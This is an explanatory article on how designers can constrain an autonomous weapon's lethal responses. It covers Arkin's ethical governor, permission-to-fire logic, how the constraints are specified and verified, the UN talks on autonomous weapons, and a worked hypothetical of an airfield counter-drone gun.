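# Keeping an autonomous weapon's lethal responses within set limits

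## Behaviours, responses and the limits placed on them

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current debate about them. Israel's Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar emitters, arguably fits the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Since no person approves each shot, anything the commander wants the weapon never to do has to be ruled out beforehand, either by the weapon's design or by the orders for where and when to switch it on.

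*Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007), a report for the US Army Research Office by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes where in the machine such limits could go. Engineers can put one central check, a governor, between the controller and the weapon to pass, change or block each lethal response. Or they can build the limits into every control routine, so that no routine can propose a forbidden lethal response.

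The report came from a project that Arkin proposed to the Army in 2006. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, put the grant at $300,000 over three years. The project surveyed military people, roboticists and policy makers about lethal robots in its first year, worked on the design in the second, and built and tested a proof of concept in the third. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab, which Arkin directed, describes the subject as the ethical application of lethal force by armed robots, covering both the robot's architecture and its interaction with an operator. In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of Tufts University lecture slides on Arkin's design, Briggs (2010) quotes him as saying that he did not expect a robot to behave perfectly in battle, but thought it could behave more ethically than human soldiers can.

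Arkin described his ideas for building limits into each routine as only "initial thoughts", and he expected the method to need more research before anyone could implement it for general use. According to the magazine, it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition at the start follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy better known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in 2012, and *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the international debate has relied widely on the 2012 wording. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

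The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may track them, rank them and time the shot by itself. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as a model of tank. The department therefore counts a weapon set to shoot any small drones that appear as autonomous, even if an operator watches it and can stop it. It calls such a weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

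Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its orders as well as its hardware. The Altius, a drone made by the US defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission unaided, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. The same drone would be an autonomous weapon if its orders let it engage without that decision.

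These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards.

### A gun that guards an airfield

One hypothetical example is a gun near the end of a runway that guards an airfield against drones. A passenger terminal lies within its range, and crewed aircraft take off and land across its field of fire all day. A radar and a camera send data to its controller. An operator in the control tower can halt the gun, but it can fire without the operator's approval because a drone that comes in low may leave only seconds to respond.

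The controller has three behaviours:

- Tracking turns the barrel to follow a drone.
- Engaging fires a burst at the point where the drone is about to be.
- Standing down stops the firing and turns the barrel to a safe bearing.

The case is invented but plausible. Directive 3000.09 provides for operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed fixed installations, so long as the targets are materiel (equipment, not people). Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November 2026 on a Pentagon memo meant to reform the department's slow approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

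Every response that includes firing is a lethal response, and the limits on lethal force apply to it even when the target is a drone with nobody on board, because any burst can kill. Rounds that miss the drone come down somewhere, possibly on the terminal, and the object on the radar may turn out to be a light aircraft with a pilot in it.

### How a behaviour turns a stimulus into a response

The designer of a behaviour-based robot writes a number of small routines, called behaviours, that run side by side. Each links something the robot senses to something it does, and no single program models the whole scene and plans every move from it. Arkin had worked in this style for years before the Army project. The 2007 report takes its notation from his textbook *Behavior-Based Robotics*, which came out in 1998, according to his Georgia Tech staff page, *Ronald Arkin*.

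For a single behaviour the notation is short:

β(s) → r

The behaviour β takes a stimulus s and returns a response r. Briggs illustrates this with a robot that can sense either an obstacle or a clear path, and can either stop or drive ahead. Its behaviour maps the obstacle to stopping and anything else to driving ahead. A full description of a behaviour gives the set S of stimuli it can interpret, the set R of responses it can produce, and the mapping β from S to R. For the gun, a response is a few numbers that specify how fast and in which direction to turn the barrel, how far to raise it, and how many rounds to fire, which may be zero.

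With several behaviours running at once the robot still needs one command for its motors and its trigger. Arkin writes the step from many proposals to one command as

ρ = C(G * B(S))

The formula reads from the inside out. Here the capital letters S, B and G stand for ordered lists, with one entry per behaviour.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the airfield gun |
|---|---|---|
| S | the stimuli the robot senses at this moment | a small drone to the north, an airliner on approach |
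| B(S) | the behaviours, each applied to its own stimulus, which gives a list of proposed responses | follow the drone; fire ahead of it; stop and turn away |
| G | the gains, one weight for each behaviour | how much each of the three proposals counts |
| G * B(S) | the proposals after multiplying the strength of each by its gain | the same proposals, some stronger and some weaker |
| C | the coordination function, the rule that turns the weighted proposals into one | add the proposals up, or let one of them win |
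| ρ (rho) | the overall response, which goes to the motors and the trigger | what the gun does |

An invented example shows how the barrel's movement depends on the gains, G, and the coordination function, C. Tracking the drone would turn the barrel right at 6 degrees per second, while standing down, triggered by the airliner, would turn it left at 10. If the gains are 1 for tracking and 0.5 for standing down, the weighted responses are 6 to the right and 5 to the left. A coordination function that adds them turns the barrel right at 1 degree per second, and one that takes the stronger turns it right at 6. Either way, the barrel keeps following the drone. If both gains are 1, the barrel turns left, at 4 degrees per second under the first function and 10 under the second. A gain of zero switches a behaviour off.

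C can add proposed turning speeds, but it has to choose between proposals for the trigger because a gun either fires or does not.

### Certainty, threshold and the null response

A sensor never simply delivers "drone". In Arkin's notation a stimulus is a pair, s = (p, λ). The first part, p, is a perceptual class, such as small drone, crewed aircraft or bird. The second, λ (lambda), is a number for how certain the perception system is of that class. Each class also has a threshold τ (tau), which people set before the mission begins. The behaviour then follows this rule:

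- if λ < τ, then r = ∅
- otherwise r = whatever function of the stimulus the designer has written

The symbol ∅ is the null response, which means doing nothing. If the threshold for "small drone" is 0.9 and the camera and radar together give a certainty of 0.8, the engaging behaviour must return ∅, so it proposes no shot. The gun may still move, because the tracking behaviour could return its own response. The gun does nothing at all only when ρ itself is ∅.

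The rule protects people only when doing nothing is the safe choice, so it can endanger them when applied to standing down. If the threshold for "crewed aircraft" is also 0.9 and the sensors report an approaching airliner with a certainty of 0.6, standing down returns ∅ and the gun receives no command to turn away. A sensible designer would set a high threshold for drones and a very low one for crewed aircraft.

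All of this depends on λ being a reliable measure of confidence in the target's identity. If the perception system misreads a shape but reports a λ of 0.95, the shape will clear the threshold as easily as a correctly identified target. Arkin's group acknowledged that accurate target recognition, with a usable measure of its uncertainty, was a major assumption of their work, and argued that it was ultimately achievable.

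### Lethal, permitted and forbidden responses

With ρ defined, a limit becomes a statement about sets. Let P (a capital rho, not a Latin P) be the set of all overall responses the robot can produce. Some of them can kill, and those make up the subset P_lethal. Arkin divides P_lethal into two parts with nothing in common:

- P_l-ethical, the lethal responses that satisfy every constraint
- P_l-unethical, the lethal responses that break at least one

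The words "ethical" and "unethical" are labels here. They mean inside and outside the constraints that somebody has written down, and a badly chosen constraint would make a terrible shot "ethical" in this sense. "Permitted" and "forbidden" are the safer words. A permissible response is then any response that is non-lethal, or lethal and within every limit, which is the same as everything in P except P_l-unethical. The null response is always permissible, since it kills nobody. The requirement on the whole system fits on one line:

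for every ρ, ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

In words, no overall response of the robot is ever a forbidden lethal one. (Readers who go to Arkin's text should know that he uses the letter C twice, for the coordination function and for the set of constraints.)

Whether a response is permitted or forbidden depends on the situation as well as on the motor command. Firing ten rounds at a bearing of 40 degrees may be permissible over empty fields and forbidden a minute later, when an airliner crosses behind the drone. Arkin therefore indexes each response by the behaviour and the stimulus that triggered it. He also requires the constraints to hold over all *discernible* situations. This qualifier matters because if the gun's sensors cannot tell a crewed microlight from a large drone, the formalism treats them as one situation, and no constraint can distinguish between them.

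The formula covers only what the weapon must not do, so a gun that never fires meets the requirement. Buyers also care whether the weapon defends the airfield. The Department of Defense makes the same point in its glossary, where minimising failures means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and does not mean "never engaging targets".

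### Where the limits come from

The constraints come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out the main duties that the law of war imposes on attacks. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. This rules out firing the gun at the airliner, or at a hobbyist's camera drone that has strayed over the fence and plays no part in any attack. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Shooting down a real attack drone can break this rule if the burst would carry on into a crowded terminal. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call the attack off if it turns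 out to be unlawful. At the airfield, that might mean checking the radar track against the list of expected flights, or holding fire until the drone has passed the terminal.

These duties fall on people. Directive 3000.09 likewise requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to comply with the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. They can use a software constraint to meet these duties, but the duties remain theirs if it fails.

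Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where, against whom and how a force may be used in a particular mission. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. The airfield's commander might allow fire only after the tower has declared an attack, only inside the perimeter, and never within ten degrees of the terminal. These rules are not in any treaty and could change next week.

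Arkin divides the constraints into prohibitions, which forbid a lethal response under stated conditions, and obligations, which require one under stated conditions. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, and prohibitions come from both those rules and the law. In his scheme, the weapon may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires the shot, so it holds fire when its orders don't address the situation.

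### Specification, verification, validation and testing

Whoever chooses the limits must also show that they hold, and engineers use four terms for the parts of that job. A specification is a written statement of the limits, exact enough to check. One line for the gun might read, "The gun does not fire when a crewed aircraft is within 300 metres of the line of fire."

Verification means showing that the system meets that line as written. Engineers can do this by mathematical proof over all possible inputs, by inspecting the code, or by testing the gun. Validation means showing that the line, and the gun built to it, suit the real airfield. For example, 300 metres may be too little for shells that burst late. The perception system may also have no class for paragliders because nobody thought of them, in which case a gun that passed verification could still shoot one down.

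The Defense Department defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or things that the commander or operator did not intend to target, including collateral damage above an acceptable level. Verification checks the weapon against written requirements, which may not fully capture what people intended, so validation has to check for any difference between the two.

Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases and recording what happens. It can serve verification or validation. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the weapon. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the weapon under conditions close to those of real use. Tests give direct evidence only about the cases tried. How much they show about other cases depends on how testers chose the sample.

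Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" testing against adversaries who adapt, including analysis of emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated. Its glossary defines neither verification nor validation, and the directive sets no number for the "sufficient confidence" that the work should provide. Those gaps matter more when the schedule is short. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the update that NSPM-11 ordered and asked what would offset the risks if a new text sped up fielding by compressing testing, verification and validation.

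## Writing the limits so that they can be checked

The controller of an autonomous gun needs conditions that it can evaluate as true or false at every moment. A human gun crew can be told to protect the airfield and avoid hurting civilians, and it works out the rest from training and from what it can see. Lawyers, commanders and engineers have to write the controller's conditions before anyone can verify or test whether the gun keeps to them.

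### Turning law and orders into conditions

The writers begin by collecting all the law and orders that bind the people who will use the weapon. Little of this can go into software as written. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, which sets how much effort a commander must make but not the conditions under which a weapon may fire. For the airfield gun, someone has to decide what counts as verification. The rule could be that radar and camera together must identify the target with a certainty of at least 0.9, after a comparison with the list of expected flights.

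Many duties can be written as prohibitions, and orders to defend something can be written as obligations. The rest have to stay with a named person. If the police phone the tower to say that the drone is theirs, no sensor on the gun will detect that, so calling off the attack remains the operator's job. The specification should list these duties too, so that a reader can tell the ones its writers deliberately left to the operator from the ones they forgot.

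### The permission-to-fire rule

Arkin's 2007 report combines prohibitions and obligations in one rule:

PTF(S) ⇔ [∀ c ∈ C_forbidden: c(S)] ∧ [∃ c ∈ C_obligate: c(S)]

Here S is the whole situation as the sensors report it, and PTF stands for permission to fire. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "for at least one", ∧ means "and", and ⇔ means "exactly when". The weapon therefore has permission to fire exactly when the situation upholds every prohibition and makes at least one obligation true. (A longer form of the rule adds an operator's override.)

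Arkin held that the absence of a prohibition was not enough to justify a shot. In his scheme, the rules of engagement must also oblige the weapon to fire. The law of war allows attacks on enemy combatants in many situations where killing them would not help the mission, so a machine that fired whenever it legally could might kill people its commander had no reason to attack.

The rule also makes holding fire the default. Suppose the crew switches the gun on with no constraints loaded. The prohibition half is a statement about every constraint in the list, and in logic such a statement counts as true when the list is empty, so the gun passes. The obligation half requires at least one constraint of a certain kind, and an empty list has none, so the gun fails that half and does not fire. With the prohibition half alone, the gun would fire at anything its behaviours proposed.

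This default covers only forgotten obligations, where the gun fails to shoot something it should have shot. It does not help if the writers forget a prohibition. Without one protecting the airport's own inspection drone, a broad obligation such as "engage every drone inside the perimeter" will apply to that drone too, which is a good reason to write obligations narrowly.

### What goes into a constraint record

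In the prototype Arkin's group built in 2009, every constraint is a record with the same fields. One of the group's example constraints protects cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Cultural-property example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Activity | whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | a label for people to read | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
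| Full description | the law or order in words | nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Classification | a category, such as discrimination or proportionality, that sets the order in which the program applies constraints | none given |
| Logical form | the condition that the program evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

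The program needs the type, the activity flag and the logical form to decide whether to block a shot. The descriptions let the operator find out why it blocked one. The prototype keeps constraints from the law of war in a long-term store and those from the rules of engagement in a short-term one, because orders change from mission to mission.

The logical form in this example does not quite match the law it implements. The full description forbids attacks on buildings, while the logical form blocks attacks on targets near them. The condition also applies only if the system has "discriminated" (identified) the target, so an unidentified vehicle outside a museum would not trigger the prohibition. This does no harm in the prototype, because an earlier step prevents it from firing at anything unidentified. If an engineer copied the record into another weapon without that step, the prohibition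 would not stop that weapon from firing at unidentified targets near such buildings.

Giving "laws of war" as a record's origin is also too vague, because a reviewer needs the article of the treaty or the paragraph of the order. The links should run both ways, from each record to the text behind it and from each clause of the text to the record or person that carries it out. Reviewers can then find clauses that nothing and nobody carries out, and records based only on someone's own idea of a good rule. When the commander amends an order, engineers can use the links to find the records they have to rewrite.

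### How specifications go wrong

"TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark" doesn't specify a distance. Somebody has to decide elsewhere how close counts as proximity, and whether to measure from the target or from the edge of the blast. Two engineers could implement the phrase in good faith and build weapons that treat the same shot differently.

Rules can also conflict. When an obligation requires a shot that a prohibition forbids, the prohibition takes precedence under Arkin's rule. If an attack drone flies straight at the terminal and the orders forbid fire in that direction, the gun will not fire at it. That may be the right choice, but the commander should make it knowingly when writing the orders. Two prohibitions can also clash. Suppose the gunnery officer forbids fire at drones more than 800 metres away, because the gun is inaccurate at that range, and the safety officer forbids fire at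 drones closer than 1,000 metres, because the wreckage could land on parked aircraft. Each rule is reasonable, but together they prevent the gun from firing at any drone. Engineers can catch this by having a program search for any situation in which the gun may fire.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, on whose work Arkin drew, described two ways rules of engagement fail. They can be so tight that a force can't defend itself or do its job, or so loose that they allow force its leaders did not want. Fixing one problem often causes the other. Raising the required certainty at the airfield from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, means the gun will shoot at fewer light aircraft by mistake but let more attack drones through. A computer search can find rules so tight that they never permit a shot. Finding rules that are too loose is harder, because someone has to think of the situations in which the gun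 should hold fire and then test the rules on each one.

Another error is to reverse the sign of a condition. In the 2007 report, a prohibition counts as upheld when its condition is true, so the condition has to describe a safe situation, such as "no crewed aircraft is within 300 metres of the line of fire". In the 2009 prototype, a prohibition counts as upheld when its condition is false, so the condition has to describe the danger. Either convention works, but mixing them reverses the limit. The table uses the condition "a crewed aircraft is within 300 metres of the line of fire", assuming that an obligation is true and no other prohibition applies.

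| Where the aircraft is | Under the 2009 convention | Under the 2007 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Within 300 metres | gun holds fire | gun may fire |
| Farther away | gun may fire | gun holds fire |

Careless testers could miss a reversed record. The gun would not fire over an empty range, and they might put that down to excessive caution. To catch the error, they need to test every record in at least two situations, one where the limit must block the shot and one where it must not.

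### Mission orders with constraints built in

Engineers can also attach constraints to the mission plan. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School describe a way to do this, mainly for underwater vehicles, in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013). They write a mission as a set of goals, each with one next step if it succeeds and another if it fails. In their example, a vehicle searches area A, takes a sample there if the search succeeds, searches area B, meets another vehicle and travels to a recovery position. The constraints on a goal must hold before the vehicle starts on it and for as long as it continues. If a constraint is violated, the goal fails and the vehicle takes the next step set for failure.

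Every constraint has to be a question with a determinable yes-or-no answer, which may come from a human supervisor, a simulation or the vehicle's own sensors. The same answers always lead to the same sequence of goals, so before the mission a person at a keyboard can play the part of the vehicle and try every combination of answers. The example mission has only 18 possible runs, counting success and failure at each step. Brutzman and colleagues want a mission specialist to test the orders exhaustively in this way, approve them and accept legal accountability for any errors.

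Such a rehearsal can expose mistakes that are easy to miss when reading. One constraint in the example sends the vehicle to goal 4 if it cannot search area A ethically. In the mission orders, goal 4 is the meeting with the other vehicle, but in the logged test the program goes on to search area B, which is goal 3. The numbering had probably shifted by one between versions of the mission. The same mistake could send an armed vehicle to the wrong place.

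The rehearsal tests only the logic of the orders and assumes that each yes-or-no input is correct. If a sonar wrongly reports that an area is clear, the vehicle will enter it even if its orders have been well tested. The underwater setting is also an easy place to start, since few civilians are there and charts show most of what is on the seabed.

### Duties with no yes-or-no answer

Proportionality is the hardest duty to put in this form. Brutzman and colleagues call the considerations behind it "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable". Someone has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Engineers can estimate the harm from the weapon's effects and the number of people nearby, but the advantage depends on the commander's plan. Stopping one drone matters more on the night when the last transport aircraft is refuelling than on a quiet afternoon, and radar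 doesn't show the difference. There is also no common unit for comparing lives with military advantage. Arkin's prototype avoided this problem by using a table of hypothetical values.

The law requires a weapon's users not to attack at all if even the least destructive shot that will work would do excessive harm. A program that only chooses the least destructive effective shot can therefore violate proportionality. It applies a simpler limit, economy of force, which means using no more force than the objective requires. Brutzman and colleagues describe this as part of proportionality.

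Other duties are hard to encode because a machine may have nothing to measure. A soldier becomes protected as soon as he or she surrenders, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. No shape, temperature or speed reliably marks either change, even though both rules are easy to state.

The writers can replace such a duty with a stricter condition that a machine can evaluate. The airfield's commander can decide in advance that no drone justifies firing towards the terminal, and put that sector off limits. This rules out some lawful shots. A person also has to make the proportionality judgement hours before the shot, so its soundness depends on how accurate the forecast was.

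### Limits on target, area, time and number

Limits on where and how long the weapon operates help keep such forecasts accurate. The longer an autonomous weapon runs and the farther it moves, the more the situation around it can change, as Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The report, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) produced jointly with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommends combining limits on the weapon with human supervision and with control of its surroundings, for example through fences and warnings.

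States have been discussing similar limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. The treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the GGE on LAWS, has drafted elements of a possible instrument in its *Rolling text* (2025). The table compares the joint report with the 18 December 2025 version of that text.

| Limit | Boulanin and colleagues | GGE on LAWS |
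|---|---|---|
| Target | a narrow profile, preferably of typical military objects such as tanks | limited types of target; use only against "military objects" |
| Area | a specific area in which the weapon can apply force | limited geographical scope and a defined perimeter |
| Duration | a limited period of activation | limited duration |
| Number | users know the type and number of munitions | a limited number of engagements |
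| Failure | the weapon stops, self-destructs or returns if it malfunctions or leaves its bounds | timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself |
| Changes during the mission | training and tighter limits where machine learning makes the weapon less predictable | no significant change to the mission parameters without human intervention |

Neither column contains a number, so a state could set a duration limit of a year and still claim to limit duration. Boulanin and colleagues worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air with a group of experts, and concluded that no single combination of measures was likely to suit every case. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to choose the figures. Boulanin and colleagues also warn against relying on target profiles alone, because a vehicle that looks military one day may carry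 civilians the next.

The UN draft recommends the measures in the table, which states "should" take, but it flatly prohibits weapons that users cannot operate in compliance with the law of war. The group reached only provisional consensus on the wording, with no part settled until the whole text was agreed.

Support for the text grew during 2026. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to use it as a basis for negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among these states. But the CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

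At the treaty's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. States will spend two years developing an instrument, and the expert group may recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). For now, a designer can use the rolling text as a checklist, but it creates no new legal duties for states.

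### Whether people can be targets at all

After the conference, the ICRC repeated its call for a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restricts the rest. If the ICRC is right about weapons that directly target humans, no specification can make them acceptable.

Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon and its surroundings can rule out legal violations, because a person's legal status can change from one moment to the next, for example through surrender. They expect weapons aimed at people to need human supervision or direct human control in all circumstances. This part of the case is practical, and it could weaken if better sensors ever make it possible to recognise surrender reliably.

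The moral argument does not depend on how well the sensors work. In a statement quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the ICRC urged states never to hand life-and-death decisions to machines. On this view, killing someone for matching a profile is wrong even when the profile is precise and the match is correct, because nobody has judged whether this particular person should die.

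Supporters of built-in limits can reply that people have made the decision, only earlier. In the scheme of Brutzman and colleagues, a named specialist has tested the orders and is accountable for them. Supporters can also draw on Arkin's hope that robots could behave better than soldiers, and argue that a ban might lead to more deaths. Both replies have some merit, but neither fully answers the objection, because someone who approves orders in advance has not judged the individual whom the weapon later kills, even if fewer people die overall.

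Tanks pose a problem for the objectors. An autonomous weapon that attacks a tank kills the people inside, who have been considered no more individually than a soldier on foot would be, yet the ICRC's proposal would restrict such weapons without necessarily banning them. One defence of treating the two differently is that a tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing, while a soldier on foot may be surrendering. That is a sensible place to draw a line, but the defence relies on the practical argument again.

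The rolling text does not settle whether people may be targets. The phrase "military objects" literally excludes people, but it appears among the measures that states "should" take, and the text's explicit prohibition on targets covers only civilians and civilian objects. A designer who accepts the objection can meet it by leaving people off the list of permitted targets. The airfield gun's list already excludes people, although its rounds could still kill a bystander.

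### Six limits for the airfield gun

A first attempt at protecting crewed aircraft might read:

"Do not fire when aircraft are nearby."

A drone is an aircraft, so the gun could never fire. "Nearby" gives no distance, and it could mean near the gun, near the drone or near the path of the rounds. The sentence also doesn't cover what happens when the radar stops working. A better version is longer:

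"The gun does not fire if any airborne object is within 300 metres of the line of fire, unless the perception system identifies that object as a small drone or a bird with a certainty of at least 0.9. The line of fire runs from the muzzle to the farthest point a round can reach. The gun does not fire if its radar data are more than half a second old."

This version treats anything unidentified as if it had a pilot in it. It makes an exception for birds because a few gulls over the runway would otherwise disarm the gun. With this exception, however, the limit does not protect a paraglider that the system mistakes for a large bird.

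The record should also include the calculation behind the 300-metre limit, because nobody could tell from the number alone when the limit had become too short. Suppose an airliner approaches at 70 metres per second, and three seconds pass between the decision to fire and the end of the last round's flight. The airliner can come 210 metres closer in that time. If the radar data is half a second old, the airliner may already be 35 metres closer than it appears, which leaves a margin of 55 metres. If the airfield later admits jets that fly at 150 metres per second, they could cover 525 metres in the same three and a half seconds, and the limit would no longer protect them.

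With the other five limits, the specification looks like this. The figures are invented.

| No. | Kind | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obligation | The gun engages an object inside the perimeter that the perception system identifies as a small drone with a certainty of at least 0.9, after the tower has declared an attack. | rules of engagement |
| 2 | Prohibition: target | The gun does not fire at an object that matches an entry on the list of expected flights, which includes the airport's own drones. | distinction and precaution |
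| 3 | Prohibition: crewed aircraft | The three-sentence limit above. | precaution, with the calculation of the distance |
| 4 | Prohibition: area | The gun does not fire on any bearing within 10 degrees of any part of the terminal. | the commander's judgement of proportionality |
| 5 | Prohibition: duration | The gun does not fire more than 15 minutes after the tower's latest declaration of an attack. | rules of engagement |
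| 6 | Prohibition: number | The gun does not begin a fourth engagement after a declaration, or fire more than 30 rounds in one engagement, until the tower makes a new declaration. | rules of engagement |

Suppose the tower declared an attack four minutes ago. A drone is inside the perimeter, the system has identified it with a certainty of 0.95, and it matches no expected flight. The shot would be the second engagement, a burst of 20 rounds on a bearing 40 degrees from the terminal. Limit 1 requires the shot, and limits 2, 4, 5 and 6 allow it. But a light aircraft is climbing out 250 metres from the line of fire, so limit 3 blocks it. Once the aircraft is more than 300 metres from that line, the gun may fire if the radar data is still fresh and nothing else is in the way.

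Precise limits also let testers check cases just either side of a boundary. If all other conditions for firing are met, the gun must not fire with an aircraft at 299 metres but must be able to fire with one at 301 metres.

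## Checking every lethal response at one central point

The airfield gun needs something to check its six limits before each shot. One option is a governor between the controller and the trigger. It checks only the overall response ρ, so the behaviours can stay as they are.

*Machine Ethics*, a survey of research on moral rules for machines, credits Arkin with the earliest proposal for a practical governor of this kind. He built a prototype in 2009 with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, colleagues in the same Georgia Tech laboratory. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe bounds.

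The governor passes any response ρ in P_l-ethical and replaces any ρ in P_l-unethical with the null response, ∅. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner later allowed it to substitute another acceptable response, such as a shorter burst from the gun.

### From a proposed shot to the final gate

The prototype considers a shot only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. The check then runs as follows:

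1. The controller sends the governor a lethal response, such as an attack on a particular vehicle.
2. An evidence generator combines this response with sensor data, information about the target and the geography of the mission. It turns them into logical assertions, which are short statements such as "Target Within Killzone", and writes them to a shared store.
3. If the identification of the target is not certain enough, the check ends without a shot.
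4. A logic interpreter loads the active constraints and tests the prohibitions. If the condition of any prohibition is true, the governor blocks the shot.
5. The interpreter tests the obligations. If none is true, the governor blocks the shot.
6. A collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the harm acceptable. If it finds none, the governor blocks the shot.
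7. The "lethality permitter", a gate in front of the motors and the trigger, passes the response or turns it into a non-lethal one. After a block, the governor reports the failed constraint to the planner, the part of the robot that can choose another tactic or route.

The governor rebuilds its evidence and repeats the check each time a response arrives. In the earlier case, a light aircraft is 250 metres from the gun's line of fire. The drone's identification is certain enough, but limit 3 blocks the shot at step 4, before the interpreter reaches the obligation to defend the airfield. If the engaging behaviour proposes the same shot two seconds later, the governor checks it again using the aircraft's new position.

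After a lethal response is blocked, the simulated robot carries on with its mission. The design also has the robot alert friendly forces to take a prisoner if the target has surrendered or is wounded. If the identification is too uncertain, the robot can manoeuvre to get a better look.

The 2009 listing of the algorithm went straight from the proportionality step to an instruction to engage the target, with no branch for cases where the search found no acceptable option. A programmer who worked from that listing alone could have built a weapon that fired in those cases. The accompanying text explained that the governor should block the shot, and Arkin and colleagues added the missing branch in their restatement.

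### Two simulated missions

The group tested the prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions, and its 2009 account describes two scenarios. In both, an uncrewed aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set route. Its orders allow attacks on groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two designated kill zones. The group set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could restrain it. They expected that a system for real use would probably have limits in its behaviours as well.

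In the first scenario, which Arkin and colleagues based loosely on a real event, enemy soldiers attend a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The aircraft identifies them and the controller orders an attack. The program classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so one of the assertions is that the target is near a cultural landmark. This makes the cultural-property prohibition true, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the planner.

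The second scenario has an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to attacking the convoy itself, and an obligation to engage enemy convoys does apply, so the governor searches for a place to drop a bomb. It rejects positions where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and chooses one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi.

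These runs show that the program can stop a forbidden attack and move a harmful one when it receives correct information. In both cases the aircraft has already identified the enemy correctly, which is the difficult part in a real war. The people who wrote the program also chose the scenarios, and neither includes a faulty sensor, a soldier who surrenders or an enemy who has studied the rules and tries to exploit them.

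Two successes also give almost no information about how often the governor would fail. A governor that failed in a third of all situations would still pass two randomly chosen tests 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3). The two scenarios are adequate as a proof of concept, which Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, was the project's purpose. He also said that its design was "just one way to do it" and that he had not intended the system for the field.

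### How the prototype limits civilian harm

The prototype determines how much harm is acceptable by comparing the expected collateral damage with the military necessity of the target. Necessity runs from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and Arkin told Weng that a person assigns it. The values in this table are hypothetical.

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor tolerates |
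|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | low |
| 3 | medium |
| 4 | medium |
| 5 | high |

Necessity levels 3 and 4 have the same limit on collateral damage, so raising a target from 3 to 4 has no effect. Level 5 has no limit, so whoever rates a target 5 switches this check off. The ratings can also be unclear. The 2009 account gives the targets in both scenarios a necessity of 2, which it describes as relatively low, but it also calls the necessity in the convoy scenario moderate. If moderate means 3, the governor could accept medium harm as well as low.

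A second table describes the weapons, also with hypothetical figures. Effectiveness is the chance of neutralising a convoy of two to four vehicles.

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
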